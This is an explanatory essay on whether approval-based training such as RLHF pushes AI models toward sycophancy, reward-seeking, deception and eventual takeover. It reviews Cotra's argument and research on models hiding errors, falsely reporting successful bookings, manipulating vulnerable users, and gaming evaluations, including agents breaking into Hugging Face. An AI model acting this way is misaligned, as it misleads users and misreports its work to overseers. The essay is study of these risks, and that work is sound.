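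Cotra uses the same comparison with evolution and accepts that Alex may end up wanting something other than reward. But Alex might still work for a high score if it had some long-term goal, because a high score would make later models more likely to resemble it and pursue the same goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* widens the idea to include a model that wants its developers to choose it for deployment, whether or not that requires a high reward. These answers defend the motive claim against Turner's objection only if training gives the model long-term goals.

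Others dispute Turner's account of reinforcement learning. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* includes a reply from the writer Gwern, who says that a broad range of methods do produce systems that aim at reward. Turner has since revised part of his argument, which assumed that a model would know nothing about reward early in reinforcement learning, when its habits form. Language models have already read about reward by then, so training could directly strengthen thoughts about it. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

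In *2025-era reward hacking*, Turner also argues that critics have confused two kinds of behaviour. A model that writes the expected test results into a program, instead of solving the problem, has found an unintended way to complete its task, but this doesn't show that it values the reward itself. Turner adds that even written reasoning about reward is ambiguous, since the model may use the word loosely to mean doing well. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* is more pessimistic. It argues that current reinforcement learning probably does lead models towards seeking reward, even on tasks where cheating is impossible, because working out what earns reward is a quick way to get it. It acknowledges that training for good conduct pushes the other way.

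None of this affects the incentive claim. Turner's account even implies that training will strengthen a habit of flattery if flattery earns reward. He disputes only that the model would flatter in order to get the reward.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject another argument for the motive claim, which the researcher Joe Carlsmith had set out. According to this argument, a very wide range of goals could lead a model to behave well in training so that it can pursue those goals later, while only a few goals are the ones its developers intended. Other things being equal, training is therefore more likely to produce a schemer.

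Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. A network can learn four-digit addition from 992 examples, even though there are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and nearly all the rules that fit the examples give wrong answers to most of the other pairs. We can infer little about the probability of outcomes from how many are possible unless we know which ones training favours. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

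Defenders answered that a sensible count gives more weight to simple rules, because many more settings of a network's parameters produce them. A weighted count correctly predicts that networks learn addition. It could still favour unintended goals, since a model that can plan well has a reason to behave well in training whatever its long-term goal is. Sceptics replied that the conclusion now depends entirely on the weights. Both sides therefore need to know the inductive bias of real networks, as ARC did to break its tie.

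The objection applies to only part of Cotra's argument. Cotra relies on something like counting to explain why Alex probably wouldn't turn out benevolent, since wanting to help people is only one of many goals that would produce the same behaviour in training. But Cotra's main reason for expecting Alex to play the training game is that it earns more reward, which doesn't depend on how many goals there are. Belrose and Pope's broader point, that networks mostly generalise as people want, counts against the generalisation claim. It doesn't affect the claim about which answers earn reward, because it concerns what a model learns from its rewards.

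### From flattery to takeover

Cotra doesn't regard flattery by itself as an existential threat, since students, employees and politicians often tell people what they want to hear. The danger comes after Magma releases a huge number of copies of Alex, which speed up research until people can no longer follow what the copies are doing. Alex would then get more reward by seizing control of the rewards than by continuing to please people, and Cotra thinks most other goals Alex might have would also be easier to achieve without human control. If Magma caught an early attempt and punished it, Alex might only learn to wait for a better chance. The step from pleasing people to seizing control depends on the motive claim, all three assumptions, and Alex's strategy carrying over from the laboratory to a very different world.

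Cotra credits Paul Christiano, who co-wrote ARC's report, as the greatest influence on these views. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He gave a reason similar to Cotra's, that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives his estimates as 10% within one year and close to 50% within three if AI companies fail to take proactive steps. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he has also called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. These odds are one expert's judgment, and they cover much more than the effects of training on human approval.

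Cotra's recent statements put more weight on how little anyone can measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Cotra also helped investigate an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Ajeya Cotra* (Patel, 2026), an interview about the case, lists Cotra as one of the investigation's three authors and attributes the work to METR and Redwood Research. The investigators found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. This is much closer to the motive claim than a flattering chatbot is, although the agents were trying to understand a test's scoring, not to win a human rater's approval.

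## What proofs and experiments show

Researchers using proofs and experiments to study approval-based training have mostly asked a narrower question than Cotra's. They ask which behaviour earns the most reward when raters are mistaken or can't see everything that happened.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider an AI that sees everything relevant to its task and a rater who sees only some of it, such as a log file. To compare two attempts, the rater has to guess what happened in each, so the rater's choices reflect how good each attempt looks, averaged over those guesses. Standard RLHF treats these choices as judgments of how good the attempts really were, so with enough comparisons it trains the AI to maximise how good its attempts look to the rater.

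A policy's apparent value breaks down exactly:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

The overestimate is the amount by which an attempt looks better than it was, and the underestimate is the amount by which it looks worse. If RLHF rejects a truly best policy and selects one that isn't truly best, the selected policy has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the rejected one. It must therefore have larger overestimates, smaller underestimates, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first "deceptive inflation". They call the second "overjustification", because the AI gives up some real value to make a better impression.

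In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI installs graphics software for a user, and the rater sees only the log. The AI can add an instruction that discards error messages, so that if the log shows no error, the rater can't tell whether the installation failed or the AI never tried it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user doesn't find out what went wrong, and not trying is worth 0. A rater who assigns probability p to a hidden failure will value the silent log at −6p. Hiding the error therefore scores higher than showing it when p is below 5/6, or about 83%. When Lang and colleagues simulated their own version of the example, the trained AI stopped hiding errors exactly where they had calculated it would.

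Suspicious raters can cause the opposite problem. In another example, a successful installation produces no message unless the AI turns on detailed logging. If the rater tends to take the lack of a message to mean that the AI skipped the step, the AI learns to produce a long log that the user would rather not see.

The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, that the rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to apparent value, and that comparisons are unlimited. It also concerns the policy that scores best, which real training may not find. Lang and colleagues admit that people don't weigh up every possible course of events as the theorem assumes, but they regard this assumption as optimistic and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. The gap between apparent and true value would vanish if the rater knew exactly how the AI behaves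 and reasoned perfectly about it, but such a rater would hardly need to look at the log.

This proves something close to the incentive claim, but for raters who lack information rather than raters who hold a false belief. It doesn't estimate how much inflation to expect in practice. It also doesn't support the motive claim, because "deceptive" here means only that the policy gains by making raters overestimate it.

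A developer who knew what raters could see, and what they inferred from it, could account for both in training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where standard RLHF had failed. The adjusted method found the best policy in three of them, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in a version of the hidden-error example. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the AI was suppressing errors, so no number of comparisons can show which of the two the rater would prefer. Raters could also ask the AI what happened, but that would help only if it answered truthfully, and getting an AI to do that is the problem ARC set out to solve.

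### When training makes a model more sycophantic

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study users who reveal a false belief in their question. They divide the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Let k stand for the optimisation pressure, which is 1/β in the earlier notation, so a weaker penalty means a larger k. Their result then amounts to

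new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average of e^(kr) over agreeing answers) / (average of e^(kr) over correcting answers)

where r is the reward model's score and the averages are over the starting model's own answers. Training raises sycophancy exactly when the first average is larger than the second.

In the earlier example, where 70% of raters held a false belief, the agreeing answer scored 0.85 more than the true one. If every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one by that much, a model that starts out agreeing 40% of the time rises to about 61% at k = 1 and about 89% at k = 3. A model that starts at 1% rises only to about 2% at k = 1 and 11% at k = 3. If 30% of raters hold the belief instead of 70%, the true answer scores 0.85 more, and the model that starts at 40% falls to about 22% at k = 1.

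Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident of the truth is almost immune to this effect, but that is right only for moderate pressure. At k = 10, the model that started out agreeing with the false belief 1% of the time would agree with it about 98% of the time.

The exponential matters because it gives extra weight to the highest scores. Suppose that all correcting answers score 0, while 90% of agreeing answers score −1 and the other 10%, which are unusually charming, score 3. Agreeing answers score lower on average, and training at k = 0.1 slightly reduces sycophancy, from 40% to 39%. At k = 1, training raises it from 40% to 61%, because the policy produces the charming answers much more often. A developer who checked only average scores would have expected sycophancy to fall.

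Strong preferences also count for more than weak ones when a reward model learns from raters. Suppose raters choose an agreeing answer over nine out of ten corrections 60% of the time, but choose the tenth correction, an excellent one, over the agreeing answer 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, yet corrections get a slightly higher average score. So raters who usually prefer agreement don't always produce a reward that favours it.

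Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added pressure from a user, who either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and the reward models scored them all. The answers that went along with the user scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

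On the remaining 60–70% of prompts, the reward models scored correction higher, so the same optimisation should make a model more truthful. Shapira and colleagues checked this by drawing several answers from a model and keeping the one with the highest score. As they drew more answers, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others. The overall effect depends on both the size of the score gaps and the number of prompts on each side. In their comparison, a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic across the full set than before that training.

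The 30–40% figure shows that the incentive is common in reward models, though it was absent on most of the prompts tested. The figure doesn't measure how often the incentive appears in ordinary conversations, because every prompt contained a mistake and the researchers had the answers written to agree or disagree with it. Companies' private reward models may also be better or worse than the public ones.

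Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the 70% example, a penalty of 0.85 would cancel the gap and leave the model agreeing as often as it did before training. They prove that the smallest penalty that prevents an increase in agreement also changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't tested the penalty in training. The method requires a reliable way to detect agreement and knowledge of which beliefs are false, so it is useful for common misconceptions but much less so for errors that the developer shares.

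### Does RLHF teach models to mislead people?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's answers mislead people, which a reward model's scores don't measure. They had people judge answers the model gave before and after training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

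The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this rule because their evaluators tended to rely on a few simple tests of their own.

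| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | All judgments that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

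Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings, but people approved of the answers more often. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading setting and by 18.3 in programming. In the first setting, evaluators did worse than a coin toss. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers instead, accuracy rose and the model misled people much less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

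*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* presented its results as the effect of a standard RLHF procedure, without any deliberate attempt to produce deception. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this. They had meant to build on the work, but when they repeated the training, the model that answered multiple-choice questions about stories gave the same letter about 98% of the time. They then found that the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), when the average story had about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The code also gave the reward models none of the story text.

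On most of these questions, the model had no way to find the true answer, so it couldn't learn to answer correctly. A reward model that can't check the facts can only reward arguments that sound right. This seriously weakens the paper's evidence, because the argument concerns a model that could give the true answer but learns to give a pleasing one.

Chandna and colleagues re-ran the reading task with the reward model based on general preferences. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, had the model reason before answering, and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it stayed around 50% in the original experiment. The reward rose along with accuracy, so the model was earning approval by getting better at the task.

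They also tested the newer model and the other changes with the stories cut short again. Accuracy stayed near chance, which shows how much the full stories mattered, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. That doesn't fit their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for the pattern. The choice of model or the new instructions must have mattered too, but they didn't have the computing budget to find out which.

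Wen's team replied that they had limited the reward models on purpose. Real raters don't have time to check a long article against every answer, and withholding the article from the reward model imitated this. They added that many developers without the largest companies' computing power also have to cut inputs short. They stood by calling the effect unintended because nobody had instructed the model to deceive or directly rewarded it for deceiving, but they accepted that people could reasonably disagree about what counts as unintended.

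The reply is fairly persuasive about intention but less so about realism. Hurried raters are a good reason to give the reward model less information, but not to hide the story from the model being trained, and the paper hadn't disclosed that the story was hidden. The evaluators also had the whole passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for.

The replication used no human evaluators, so it can't show whether people would still accept more of the remaining wrong answers. It also covered only one of the three settings. In the programming task, Chandna and colleagues found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the model's programs, which may have led the model to write dense code, but they didn't repeat the training with those limits removed. The original experiment remains good evidence that training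 on a reward that can't detect errors can make errors more convincing to people, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They call this "clearly true" in theory and say it has happened in products. They attribute the product cases to ratings from users, which they distinguish from ratings by paid annotators.

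### Training on users' own ratings

Companies have good reasons to train AI on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from their products. The ratings are free and plentiful, and they measure whether customers are satisfied. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested what such training might do. Carroll is also one of the critics of the Wen experiment.

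One study used language models to play a chatbot's users, and repeatedly trained the chatbot on the conversations that these users rated highest and lowest. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket or a restaurant table, and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. This closely resembles the hidden-error example of Lang and colleagues, but the chatbot here was a language model that had already had safety training. In other settings, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use and to endorse extreme political views. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

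Williams and colleagues then had only 2% of users in the therapy setting reward harmful answers, and gave the chatbot notes about each user's character. It learned to behave badly with that small group and properly with everyone else. It gave a man who had shouted at his staff and his wife sensible advice about his anger when the notes described him as independent, but told him that his wife should be more submissive when they described him as gullible. This behaviour fits Cotra's earlier argument that a model can exploit its opportunities without giving up reward anywhere else.

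The experiment is weaker evidence that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone. When the researchers gave it a private space to reason in, some of what it wrote was consistent with a strategy, but more often it justified the answers that training had rewarded. A habit that depends on who the user is could produce the same behaviour.

The safeguards worked poorly. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about its success, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed little or no change, probably because they didn't recreate the situations in which the chatbot misbehaved.

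All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad answers. The experiment shows what a model can learn from such users, but not how many real users are like them.

User ratings are easier to exploit than paid ratings for several reasons. One is that a chatbot may have a lot of information about a user, from the conversation or from stored memories, and can adapt its answer to that person. It usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. This difference shrinks when paid raters hold the conversations themselves, because they then reveal something about their own views.

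Users also rate answers to questions they wrote themselves. If a question contains a mistake, the user who wrote it is likely to believe the mistake, whereas a separate rater may not. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training makes models more sycophantic when the same people write the prompts and rate the answers, but they haven't tested this. Users may also rate an answer before they can tell whether it is true. For example, someone told that a restaurant table is booked may give a thumbs-up and learn only on arriving that it isn't.

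OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case from a real product. According to OpenAI, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear two days after the release. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and later began restoring the previous version.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers on too much attention to short-term feedback. Its longer account is more cautious about the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI thought user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because they sometimes favour agreeable answers, but it didn't publish a test of the update without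 those ratings.

OpenAI's tests before launch had the same weakness as the ones Williams and colleagues tried. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway.
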